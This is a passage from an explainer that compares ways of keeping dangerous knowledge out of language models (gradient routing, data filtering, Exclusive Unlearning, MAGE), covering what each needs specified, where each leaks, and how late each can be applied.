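| Gradient routing and SGTM | Some labelled documents or words, before pretraining | In texts too unlike the labelled ones for absorption to work |
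| Filtering | A topic boundary that software can apply to every document, before pretraining | In documents that the filter misses |
| Exclusive Unlearning | The permitted uses | Close to the permitted uses |
| MAGE | The name of the target | In facts that the model rarely mentions |

Missed documents matter most for filtering, because the model learns from them in full. Routing can tolerate more of them, but it slows training and may damage other knowledge. A hospital could describe the permitted uses of a medical assistant fairly completely, but the maker of a general-purpose model could not list every permitted use or every danger.

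The methods also differ in how late a developer can change the specification. A developer who discovers a new dangerous subject after training can still apply MAGE, or Exclusive Unlearning if the model has a narrow purpose, but would have to pretrain the model again to filter or route the subject.
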